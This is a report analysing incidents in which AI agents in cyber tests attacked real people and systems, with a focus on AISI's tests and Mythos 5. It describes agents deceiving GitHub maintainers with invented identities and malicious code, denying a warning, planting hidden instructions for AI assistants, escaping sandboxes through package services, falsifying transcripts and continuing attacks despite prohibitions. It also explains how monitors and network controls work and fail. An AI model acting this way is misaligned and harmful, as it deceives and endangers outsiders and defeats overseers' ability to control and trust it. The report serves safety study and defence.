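Eight days after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had been acting against real people on the internet. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not have to break out of the test environment. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers to be switched off. It made both choices to see what the models could do in the position of a capable human attacker, and it describes both as common practice in tests of the most advanced models.

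### 122 runs on two ranges

The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems, and none tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI. This isolation did not protect the public, however. The institute wrote in August that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the agents it had told to attack computers had freer access to the internet than the agents in any other evaluation.

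AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the runs, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their runs, but about nine runs each is too few to show that they would always do so.

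If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally likely to go out of scope, the chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten out-of-scope runs would have been about 1 in 60. This estimate assumes the runs were independent, which is not quite true because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left online.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's long effort, so the total is not a count of separate attacks. The 19 also include messages that an agent left for other agents, although Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described all of them as attempts to hack third parties. GPT-5.6 Sol used public relay services for its attack tools, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. This was out of scope by AISI's standard because the services were real and the task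 did not require them.

### Malicious code and invented supporters

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent looking for another way into the range searched GitHub, a platform where developers publish and work on code, for words connected with the fictional scenario. It found a public project unrelated to the test and apparently took it for part of the exercise. The agent then tried a supply-chain attack, which means corrupting software that the real target might install.

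To succeed, the agent had to persuade one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It opened an account and proposed a change that looked like a fix but contained malicious code. It then emailed both maintainers under invented identities, sent five file transfers and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants, according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

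When a member of the public warned that the proposed change contained malware, the agent denied it. The agent then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Its reasoning shows that it timed this message to look like independent support. It also edited its earlier posts to make them appear harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The whole sequence lasted about 34.5 hours.

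In a separate run, another Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account on the public internet so that agents working on the same task could use it. Strangers could have used the account too, whereas OpenAI's agents had shared their discoveries inside the company's package service.

### What happened to the people involved

The maintainer rejected the change. The person who gave the public warning had been suspicious of the code and had run it in an isolated environment built for examining such material, which the agent could briefly access. If a less careful person had run the code on an ordinary computer, the agent would have gained access to that computer.

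AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, not because a technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. The finding also leaves out some of what happened to people who had not agreed to take part in a test. Fictitious people pressed the maintainers to accept malware, and the person who warned the maintainers faced a public denial backed by a false witness.

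GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service. Before AISI published its report on 4 August, it and GitHub removed what the agents had left on the platform and notified the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

### One hour to contain, three days to notice

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff started reviewing its activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. They treated the discovery as a security incident, halted the related tests and cut off staff access to the strongest models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. By comparison, OpenAI had taken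 five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs on 19 July.

The out-of-scope behaviour had begun three days earlier, so detection was much slower than the response. AISI identified the full set of cases only afterwards, through automated searches and expert review of the transcripts. The alert also involved some luck, because the agent had chosen a conspicuous network, and the same posts sent over an ordinary connection might not have triggered one.

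### AISI's explanation

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets, but AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. It had some warning. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which found cheating in all of the institute's own cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than sending malware to strangers, and four days is little time to redesign a range, but AISI could have restricted internet access or postponed the runs.

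AISI thinks the agents acted as they did to solve the task, which was hard. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the faulty prompt in some runs wrongly marked the intended entry point as out of scope, so an agent that obeyed it could not solve the task as designed. But some agents went out of scope even with the correct instructions.

The system prompt also encouraged persistence, with the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and advice to try different methods and tools. This is normal elicitation and would have been harmless on a sealed range. The Record wrote that the agent created its fake personas and sent its phishing emails "all without human instruction". That is true of the deception, but people had told the agent to attack a network and to keep trying.

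AISI had not told the model which online actions were prohibited, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report, which lists five possible contributing factors. The prompt also did not rule out social engineering (manipulating people to get access). AISI says such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In effect, the institute relied on the models' own judgement to protect outsiders.

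AISI had only its general security monitoring during the test. Monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the agent's actions sooner. AISI has since rebuilt its controls and no longer allows open internet access by default. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### Why Mythos 5 continued

AISI and Anthropic also investigated the model's behaviour. They shared transcripts but published separate reports on 23 October. AISI's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes experiments that recreated the moment just before the agent submitted its code change. The models in these experiments used simulated tools and had no internet access.

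A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in long runs the harness periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers edited this summary to change what the model seemed to have learned so far. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

The original summary called the maintainers "personas", so the agent's guess that they were fictional had become part of its notes. This probably made the mistake harder to correct. The researchers replaced the word with neutral terms in all their experiments. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainers were not authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people.

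With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it still continued the attack. Even with all 16 clarifications, it did so in every one of 25 runs. ("Continuing" here includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one.)

The edited summary still listed the malicious code change among the next steps, so the model had contradictory notes. A careful agent would have stopped to resolve the contradiction, but failing to do so is not the same as disobeying a clear order. The researchers also tested the model with a clear order, by adding a section that instructed it not to attack the maintainers. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

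Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs concerning, but note that limits on scope usually appear in the prompt, not in a summary. The other 22 runs show that an explicit prohibition usually stopped the attack when 16 clarifications had not. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiments on the PyPI incident, a reminder about scope usually stopped Mythos 5 at once. A clear rule about the internet in AISI's prompt might therefore have prevented much of the harm the agents attempted, but it would not have been a reliable barrier.

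### Reasoning towards a convenient answer

The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", much the same fault that Anthropic called biased reasoning in its own incidents. They identified 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which they report in 90 per cent of responses, was that the project contained an instruction file for Claude. Such a file is just as likely if the maintainer is a person who uses Claude to write code. Other arguments were circular, such as that the exercise must be solvable and the maintainer must therefore be part of the solution. In 12 per cent of responses, the model took the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, as Mythos 5 had done in the PyPI incident.

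Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All the invalid arguments also supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and invalid arguments for a true conclusion are harder to recognise.

The change over time is more convincing. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of its attack, and it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to have caused this. Claude Opus 5 reviewed what Mythos 5 had learned during each of the 25 runs and judged that this information pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs and supported a link in only one. These judgements came from another Claude model and could be wrong, but Anthropic had found a similar drift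 in the PyPI incident, which had a different target.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded Mythos 5 for completing tasks even when it relied on false conclusions. They could not test this because they lacked details of its training. Their suggestion is consistent with Anthropic's admission that it released a version of Mythos 5 trained without exercises in accepting that a task cannot be completed.

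### Whether the agent believed its targets were real

The evidence on this point is mixed. According to iTnews, the agent reasoned during the incident that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet treated the developers as part of the test. These views are compatible because a test designer could create fictional developers on a real website. The agent's lies do not settle the question either, because it would have needed to deceive even a simulated maintainer to get the code accepted.

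The October experiments show that a correct understanding would probably not have stopped the agent, which weakens the defence that Mythos 5 attacked real people only because it thought they were fictional. They cannot show what the agent believed in July, because the researchers had corrected its notes.

Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model. An attack therefore does not show that the model knowingly chose to harm someone. A direct question makes the model consider something it might otherwise ignore, so it may give the right answer and then fail to apply it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

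Sometimes the model did consider the risk but dismissed it. In one rerun, Mythos 5 noticed that a real user was active in a discussion it planned to tamper with, decided that the situation was "presumably staged" and went on to attack. In another experiment, the researchers told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, while the other models usually did. The investigation took place in a simulation, so it is unclear what the right conclusion would have been.

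### Other models in the same position

Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

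To find out whether the problem went beyond this one incident, the researchers created 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the permitted scope.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
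| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Every run began with a summary of failed attempts, so these figures do not estimate how often the models would do this in an ordinary test. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were low mainly because of practical obstacles, so these models might attack more often if it were easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. The other models that held back more often reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

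Astra's 32 per cent contrasts with OpenAI's own test, in which the model never tried to attack the decoy targets. The tests differed in design, and in 89 per cent of AISI's runs Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated. It might behave differently if it treated the results as real. But its instructions did not permit the attacks even within the simulation.

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Telling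 the two explanations apart would require a test that the newer models do not recognise as a test.

The researchers also advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour because a model says its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated. OpenAI detected the same belief outside tests, in 0.76 per cent of the traffic from its internal use of models.

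## What is gained and risked by testing without safeguards

In all three groups of incidents, the testers had switched off the cyber classifiers to measure the most a model could do. The table compares the tests, using accounts published by Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI.

| | Anthropic and Irregular | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections removed | Cyber classifiers and the usual misuse monitoring | Cyber classifiers, production instructions and auto-review | Cyber classifiers |
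| Internet | Open by mistake | Closed, but agents broke out | Open on purpose |
| What the prompt said | "Simulation" with no internet access; no limits on where to look | Use only the specified flaw | Named permitted and forbidden networks; no rules for using the internet |
| State of the task | Target lost in two of four incidents | Models had never solved 198 of 898 tasks | Hard; some prompts wrongly ruled out the intended route |
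| Who detected it | Anthropic, in later transcript reviews | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | AISI's general security monitoring, after three days |
| Harm | Intrusions into real organisations; live data read and a user account deleted | Intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems; credentials and private code taken | No resulting real-world harm found; agents tried to deceive real people into approving or running malicious code |

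Agents acted on real systems whether the internet connection was open by design, open by mistake or supposedly closed. As far as is known, none of the agents ran on a helpful-only model; METR understands that even OpenAI's research model was not one. Leaving safety training in place therefore did not stop the agents from acting on real systems. Many of them had a task that they could not complete in the permitted way, although Mythos 5's attack through PyPI is an exception.

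These common features did not necessarily cause the incidents. Most runs that had them passed without incident, including 112 of AISI's 122, and the table includes only tests in which something went wrong.

### The case for removing safeguards

A cyber classifier cannot easily distinguish a hacking test from a real attack, because the agent does similar things in both. Anthropic ran the transcripts of its three July incidents through the classifiers of three released models. A single flag is enough to end a session, and each classifier triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the end of the instructions for the exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns, including many from before the model reached the internet.

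The classifiers would therefore have prevented the incidents only by blocking the tests themselves. OpenAI's filters would likewise have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. With such filters on, strong and weak models would both score close to zero.

Developers need to know how a model scores without safeguards to decide how good its safeguards must be. The risk from misuse is roughly the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, multiplied by the harm the model could then help cause. Testing without safeguards gives information about that harm. If a developer tested the model only with safeguards, good ones would make it look harmless, and the developer might wrongly conclude that weaker ones would be enough.

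Attackers can get past safeguards by tricking a filter, stealing a model's weights or using somebody else's access, as the Discord group did with Mythos Preview. Some organisations also have permission to use an unfiltered model. According to Anthropic, its partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards, so testing it without them measures a model that people outside the company have.

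Defenders sometimes need unfiltered models too. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, but the model's cyber classifiers initially interfered with the work. OpenAI then gave them access without the classifiers, which METR calls crucial to its work. Hugging Face had the same problem with other companies' models when it investigated the attack.

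However, a score from a test without safeguards is more accurate for some attackers than for others. According to CSIS, AI can supply some of the skills and resources that an attacker lacks. Someone who has stolen the model's weights can run it without any filter, but someone with an ordinary account must first get past the filter, so the test overstates what the account holder could do. CSIS recommends that evaluators disclose such limitations, and argues that safe tests should not try to reproduce real conditions perfectly.

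### The case against

A better measurement benefits the developer and, eventually, the public, but people who never agreed to the test bear part of the risk. The incidents show that a test can be more dangerous than the product it is meant to make safe. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, where models usually have more safeguards.

AISI also sees a benefit in the incidents, describing what happened as the kind of behaviour the institute exists to uncover. This is partly right, since developers might not have thought to look for this behaviour without the incidents. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had never included a cyber exercise with mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and no solution within the permitted scope.

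But finding this conduct did not require real victims, since AISI and Anthropic both later reproduced much of it with simulated tools. One weakness of simulations is that a model is correct when it justifies an attack by calling its surroundings fake. Simulations can still show that a model is willing to attack strangers once it has convinced itself that its surroundings are fake, which is the most important finding from the Mythos 5 cases.

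Some of the runs that caused harm were also poor measurements. An agent that spends hours attacking the wrong company reveals little about whether it could have broken into its intended target. At OpenAI, the scorer would have given agents credit for flags they had obtained by cheating.

The records became less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified some of the recorded tool use in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it studied. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials of the technique, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that its own logs were unaffected, but outside investigators had to work with transcripts that the agents had partly altered.

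### How often a test goes wrong

Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Developers run cyber tests many thousands of times, so even a rate this low can make an incident likely. The pass@k formula, which assumes that runs are independent, gives about a 4 per cent chance of at least one incident in 1,000 runs at this rate, and about a 35 per cent chance in 10,000. For as many runs as Anthropic reviewed, the chance would be 99.8 per cent.

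However, the six runs were not independent. Four of them repeated one exercise, and in each Opus 4.7 attacked the same company because of the same similarity in names. If these four runs count as one event, the total is three events, and the chance of at least one in a campaign of the same size falls to about 95 per cent (1 − e^−3 ≈ 0.95).

All six runs also depended on the same kind of configuration error. If somebody had closed the connection, there would probably have been no incidents. The formula cannot represent this shared fault because it treats every run as independent. At OpenAI the dependence was even stronger because the agents recruited one another through a message board.

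The fourth Anthropic incident, from January, raises the number of runs with unauthorised access to seven. That run belonged to a set of transcripts that the first review had missed, so the new rate is not seven in 141,006. Calculating it would require the number of runs in the missed set. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search would not be useful either, because that search covered much more than hacking tests.

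The fourth incident was a separate event that did not involve the matching company name. It shows that the problem began at least three months earlier than Anthropic had first reported. It also involved an older model, so the problem was not limited to the newest and most capable ones.

AISI's rate, 10 runs in 122, is nearly 2,000 times as high as Anthropic's, but the two figures measure different things. AISI counted runs with any out-of-scope action, including messages that one agent left for others, whereas Anthropic counted only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system. Most of AISI's ten runs would probably not meet that definition. AISI also gave every agent open internet access, used difficult ranges and ran Mythos 5, the model most prone to this behaviour, in more than a third of its runs.

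Neither rate is a good forecast for a different test. But a developer that repeated a campaign of Anthropic's size under the same conditions should expect at least one incident. The fact that any single run is very unlikely to go wrong is therefore a poor reason to accept the risk.

### Keeping behavioural limits when the filters come off

Testers can remove some safeguards and keep others. Misuse filters block the hacking that the tester wants to measure, so the tester could switch them off. The tester could still keep behavioural limits, such as instructions to stay within bounds, which are meant to stop the agent from acting outside its task.

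In principle, forbidding out-of-scope actions should have little effect on valid scores, because those actions rarely earn valid points. A flag that an agent obtains by breaking into Hugging Face doesn't show whether it can exploit the assigned flaw. Forbidding the break-in can lower the valid score only indirectly, for example if the model becomes too cautious or gives up too soon. This argument is weaker when testers want to know whether a model can break into a network by any means. Real attackers do corrupt software that their targets install, so a ban on that method could hide a real ability. To measure that ability under the ban, testers would have to add a simulated version of the attack to the range.

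The best evidence for this approach is that attempts on outside systems fell sharply when OpenAI restored the instructions and agent software from its products, compared with tests under the simpler, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models.

The effect is very large, but OpenAI writes only that the tendency "can drop over 100x", which may describe the best result rather than the typical one. OpenAI also names ChatGPT's software in one passage and Codex's in another, so it is unclear exactly what it tested. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough in a very large campaign. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. The number could have been lower still, because fewer agents would have been recruiting others, but a single agent was enough to start the main message board.

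Where OpenAI reports the drop, it does not give the models' ExploitGym scores under the same instructions, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the instructions lower those scores. A simple experiment would run the same model on the same tasks with and without the production instructions, and report both valid solutions and out-of-scope attempts. With one attempt at each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in each condition, and a success rate of around 42 per cent, a drop in that rate of more than about five percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. A second comparison could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software.

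Other results give some idea of how much refusals lower a model's score. In the first ExploitGym experiments, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and solved 54 of the other 862. If the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest, it would have solved about two of them had it tried (36 × 54 ÷ 862 ≈ 2.3). That would be a small loss, but the same number of refusals would lower a stronger model's score by more.

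Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that developers may overestimate how much such limits hurt performance. The company had doubts about the exercises that trained the model to accept that a task is impossible, partly because of weak evidence that they made it lazy. After further experiments, Anthropic no longer believes the exercises were particularly responsible for the laziness. However, this evidence is about training and general usefulness, and does not show how a cautious prompt would affect a model's score on a cyber evaluation.

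Automated review of an agent's actions is harder to keep in place during a hacking test. Anthropic checked what auto mode, a feature of its coding product that blocks dangerous actions, would have done in the three July incidents. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. The research model's attack looked much like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

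In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Auto mode would therefore probably have helped in both cases, but Anthropic does not use it in cyber evaluations because it flags too much. OpenAI found that its own auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Testers would also need to know how many legitimate actions auto-review would stop before judging whether it suits a hacking test.

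Keeping the behavioural limits is therefore a sensible default, and the case is stronger for instructions than for automated reviewers. But someone who steals a model can discard its instructions and train away some of its caution, so a developer may still need a few runs without these limits to find out what such a person could do.

### Scope, effort and a way to stop

The easiest precaution is to state the scope clearly. Anthropic now asks evaluators to list the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the claim becomes false and may lead the agent to treat real systems as simulated, but the instruction still applies.

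A clear scope should not hide much of an agent's ability, because the agent can still attack the intended targets at full strength. However, its effect fades. When Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 came immediately before the action, the model stopped in 90 per cent of reruns, but a single turn in between cut that to 55 per cent. Testers could repeat the reminder throughout a long run, but even a reminder immediately before the action did not always work.

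The wording of the instructions may also matter. ExploitGym instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that other approaches would fail. Many agents treated this as an obstacle to a good score and put great effort into deceiving the scorer. A rule about which systems the agent may touch, separate from the rules for scoring, might have worked better, though nobody has published a direct comparison from that test.

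Limiting reasoning effort would probably reduce misconduct too, since participation in OpenAI's message board rose with reasoning effort. METR's reconstruction shows how one agent's large budget can affect many other agents. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and much more budget left. While it was active, the second agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board.

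However, a low limit on effort would hide real ability, because strong models can keep making progress for many hours. It might be better to start with short runs and extend only those in which the agent is making legitimate progress. At OpenAI, shorter runs on the tasks that no model had solved would have removed much of the incentive to cheat without lowering the current score. But testers might then miss the first model able to solve one, so they would need to retry those tasks occasionally under tighter control.

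Giving the agent an honest way to stop has fewer drawbacks. Anthropic's research model always took such an exit when it had just lost its target, but later, when it was already considering whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in only 40 per cent of reruns. The exit therefore works best if the agent has it from the start, before it starts looking for other routes.

An agent that can exit a task early may give up on one it could have solved. Testers can measure this by including tasks with known solutions and counting how often the agent abandons them. They can also record early exits separately from failures and rerun those tasks without the option to exit. This would preserve the measurement while limiting the riskier runs to a small number of tasks.

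### Removing safeguards in stages

Testers could also remove safeguards in stages. They could begin with the filters off but the behavioural limits on, a sealed network and short runs. If the agents stayed within scope, the testers could allow more time and then remove the limits one by one. Runs with a helpful-only model or internet access would come last, in small numbers and with a person watching.

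Staging also lets testers stop once they have their answer. If a model with its behavioural limits in place already shows enough ability to require a developer's strongest protections, removing the limits would add risk without changing the decision. The more dangerous runs are worthwhile only when the result is still in doubt and could affect what the developer does.

Anthropic already follows parts of this approach. It asks outside evaluators to let a model probe the sandbox under close supervision before the main runs. If a test needs internet access, it works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. It has also varied its rules for training by level of risk. After a pause of several weeks, most of its reinforcement learning resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until a person could review them.

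A clean early stage gives only limited reassurance. If 300 independent runs pass without an out-of-scope act, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one per cent, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 23,500, they would need about 70,000 clean runs. The result also applies only to the conditions they tested, because an agent that behaves well for an hour may behave differently after twenty hours. Early stages can reveal a model like Mythos 5, which went out of scope in about a fifth of its runs at AISI, but they are likely to miss rare behaviour.

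### Whether the fault lies in training

Some critics think that attention to the test set-up misses the main problem. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the OpenAI case, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Cotra argues that testers can strengthen a sandbox, but "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months". If those agents have the same motives, they will search just as hard for weaknesses in the new sandbox.

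Anthropic's experiments support the view that training matters. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model was then willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete a task. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several released models. In a later, simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did.

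Models also differ widely when the set-up is similar. In another simulation, the only way to finish a task was to probe or break the sandbox boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross the boundary in 70 per cent of runs and Mythos 5 in 59 per cent, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic is cautious about the exact order of the models, but small differences between the runs are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

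Better training can reduce biased reasoning. A partly trained version of Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. After Anthropic trained it further on a wider range of alignment exercises, it averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Flawed exercises are common, however. During a freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Some had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

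Others place more of the blame on the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four independent model failures. This view does not explain the differences between the models. It also applies poorly to the other two groups of incidents, because OpenAI's agents broke out of the company's own environment and AISI had opened the connection itself.

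A stronger reply to Cotra is that testers cannot yet tell whether training has worked. Anthropic's checks before release did not show how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Its later investigation found no single cause, and the milder biased reasoning it saw during training did not become more common as training went on. Newer models do better in simulations, but they may recognise some of the simulations as tests. Evaluators often receive a model before anybody has good evidence about its behaviour, so they cannot rely on the model behaving well to protect other people.

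Better training also offers less protection when testers use a helpful-only model, because that model lacks some of the training that would restrain it. The evidence supports Cotra's objection to relying on security alone. But a new sandbox can protect the next test, while better training only takes effect with the next model and may be missing from the versions that testers most need to contain.

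## How test environments are isolated after the incidents

OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic have all changed their test environments since July 2026, and OpenAI has published the most detailed plan. It now designs its research systems assuming that an agent may take over any one machine or service, so other barriers must hold when one fails. AISI likewise writes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, gave similar advice to anyone who tests AI for hacking ability. Its *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

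### Indirect egress

A machine with no internet connection of its own can still reach the internet if it can get a connected service to pass on its requests. This is indirect egress, which OpenAI calls transitive internet access. Testers can look for it by mapping the network, with an arrow from one machine to another wherever the first can get the second to act on its requests. If any chain of arrows leads from the agent to the internet, the agent has a way out, even if its direct connection is blocked.

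In OpenAI's July tests, the container connected to the package service, which connected to the internet. OpenAI now also treats cloud infrastructure and private network links as possible steps in such a chain. A software flaw can create a connection that is missing from a map of the connections, so the map is easier to trust when it has few services on it.

Testers can cut the agent's connection to the package service and install the packages before the run, or they can stock the service in advance and disconnect it from the internet. They can also keep both connections and restrict which requests the service accepts. OpenAI tried this in early July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Cutting a connection is safer because it depends much less on the service's software being free of flaws, but testers then have to guess which tools the agent will need.

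Agents that can both write to and read from the same service can use it to communicate, even if the service is disconnected from the internet. A package source therefore needs to be read-only for agents, or each run needs its own copy. OpenAI has removed the package service from its container system, and in August it was isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that high-risk workloads could still reach.

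### Barriers around the agent

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run inside virtual machines that limit access to the host. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends the requirement for stronger isolation to software that an agent's output could compromise. This isolation addresses what happened on 19 July, when agents took control of the machine that hosted their container. It would not have helped in the other two groups of incidents, because AISI's agents already ran in virtual machines and did not try to leave them, and Irregular's environment had an open internet connection.

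OpenAI's technical report also describes an incident on 9 July that shows why the network needs its own controls. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the outbound network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which gave it a route around both the virtual machine and the network controls.

For high-risk workloads, OpenAI now limits network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster's infrastructure. Further controls are meant to prevent an agent, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. A second barrier is most useful against misconfigurations like the one in Irregular's tests, where a single error made the internet reachable.

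The benefit depends on the two barriers failing independently. Suppose each is misconfigured in one run out of 100. If the errors are independent, both barriers are open in one run out of 10,000. But if a single mistake also opens both in one run out of 1,000, perhaps because the same script configures them, the chance that both are open is about 0.001 + 0.01² = 0.0011, or 11 times as high. So it helps to have different people set up the barriers with different software. It also helps to check from inside the sandbox, before each run, that forbidden connections fail. OpenAI is adding regular automated tests of its controls.

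A network barrier can block every destination except those on an approved list. Such a list would have prevented much of what went wrong at AISI, which had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. Agents limited to a few download sites could not have used email, file-transfer services or Tor. An approved list would also have protected the real company whose name resembled that of Irregular's fictional one, because the real company's address would not have been on it.

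A list of sites may still be too coarse. GitHub hosts many hacking tools, but it also hosts the project that Mythos 5 attacked. To use GitHub safely, testers would have to allow downloads while blocking new accounts and posts, or copy the tools into the range beforehand. In August, AISI promised "fine-grained network controls" for its ranges, and by October it reported tighter controls on internet access.

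Credentials need limits too, as the shared login for OpenAI's package service showed. The Australian guidance recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that testers can revoke quickly. A one-hour credential that an agent steals at a random moment will work for another 30 minutes on average, whereas a permanent one works until somebody notices the theft. But better credentials alone are not enough, since OpenAI's agents built new message boards within days of losing the shared login.

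### Watching a test as it runs

Monitoring matters because any of these barriers may fail. The testers had no monitoring designed to follow the test live in any of the three groups of incidents. OpenAI now requires live monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. Since 7 August, when the company determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the requirement has covered all use of Astra with tools.

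OpenAI's system works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The detectors have to use little computing power because they run constantly, while the investigators can be slower because they handle only a small part of the traffic.

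OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored model, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, cost $168. If cost rises in proportion to computing, monitoring would add about $34. That is small for one cyber test, but the total would be large for a company that monitors much of its training.

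A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistakes, as Anthropic's monitor did in the PyPI incident. Network monitoring avoids this weakness because the agent's reasoning doesn't change how a connection to a real address appears in the traffic. AISI discovered its incident through unusual network traffic. OpenAI is combining both kinds of monitoring, with detectors for unusual traffic volumes and for data leaving the network, more sensors on host machines, and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent accesses them.

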